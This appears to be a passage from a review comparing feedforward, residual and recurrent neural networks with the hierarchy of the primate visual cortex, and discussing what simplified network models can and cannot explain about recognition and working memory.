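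Skip connections make a layer's position even less informative. Take three ResNet blocks that all apply the same K, and suppose for simplicity that K is linear. The output is

(1 + K)³x = x + 3Kx + 3K²x + K³x

Of the eight routes through the three blocks, one carries the input to the end unchanged, three apply K once, three apply it twice, and one applies it three times. On average, a route passes through one and a half blocks. A unit at the end of the third block mixes results from all these depths, which fits Nonaka and colleagues' finding that networks with skip connections tend to follow the order of visual areas less closely.

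### What a simplified model can explain

A model that included every loop in the brain might be no easier to understand than the brain itself. Doerig and colleagues argue that models should keep the essential mechanisms and drop details that cognition does not depend on. They compare the process to astronomy. When planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's laws and looked for an unseen planet, and they gave up the laws only much later, when such repairs stopped working. On this view, adding feedback to a network is a normal repair to the model. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte consider whether recognition relies mainly on a forward pass, while loops handle adjustments such as attention, but they think recurrence plays a larger role.

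A one-way stack of layers fits the brain's first response to an image well. Anthes and colleagues found that information about the image appeared in V1, then V4, then IT. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* calls the feedforward account a simple but powerful first-order framework, but notes that IT activity keeps changing even when the image does not. For easily recognized objects, a feedforward model can explain how a series of transformations makes their identity available in IT within about a tenth of a second.

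An order of regions can also be useful without a strict chain. *Inversion of a large-scale circuit model reveals a cortical hierarchy* describes a view in which several association networks share the top level, so the order has ties. Abulikemu and colleagues used gradient 1 to shape the connections of recurrent networks, one for each participant in a study of schizophrenia. Inputs entered at the sensory end, and the answer came from the association end. The networks had no stacked layers to match with regions, but those with a wider gradient learned working-memory tasks more efficiently. However, the order ran only from low to high, with no separate motor end.

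A feedforward model can show that a series of transformations is enough to get from a stimulus to a response, and it can suggest what the intermediate results might look like. It can't explain why some images take the brain 30 milliseconds longer than others, since every input passes through the same number of layers. It also can't explain how people remember what to do. Participants in Ito and colleagues' study read the rules and then had to keep them in mind for three trials, whereas the network received the rules and both stimuli at once. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with the feedforward version of their model, so they had to add a separate memory to hold the cue until the squares appeared.
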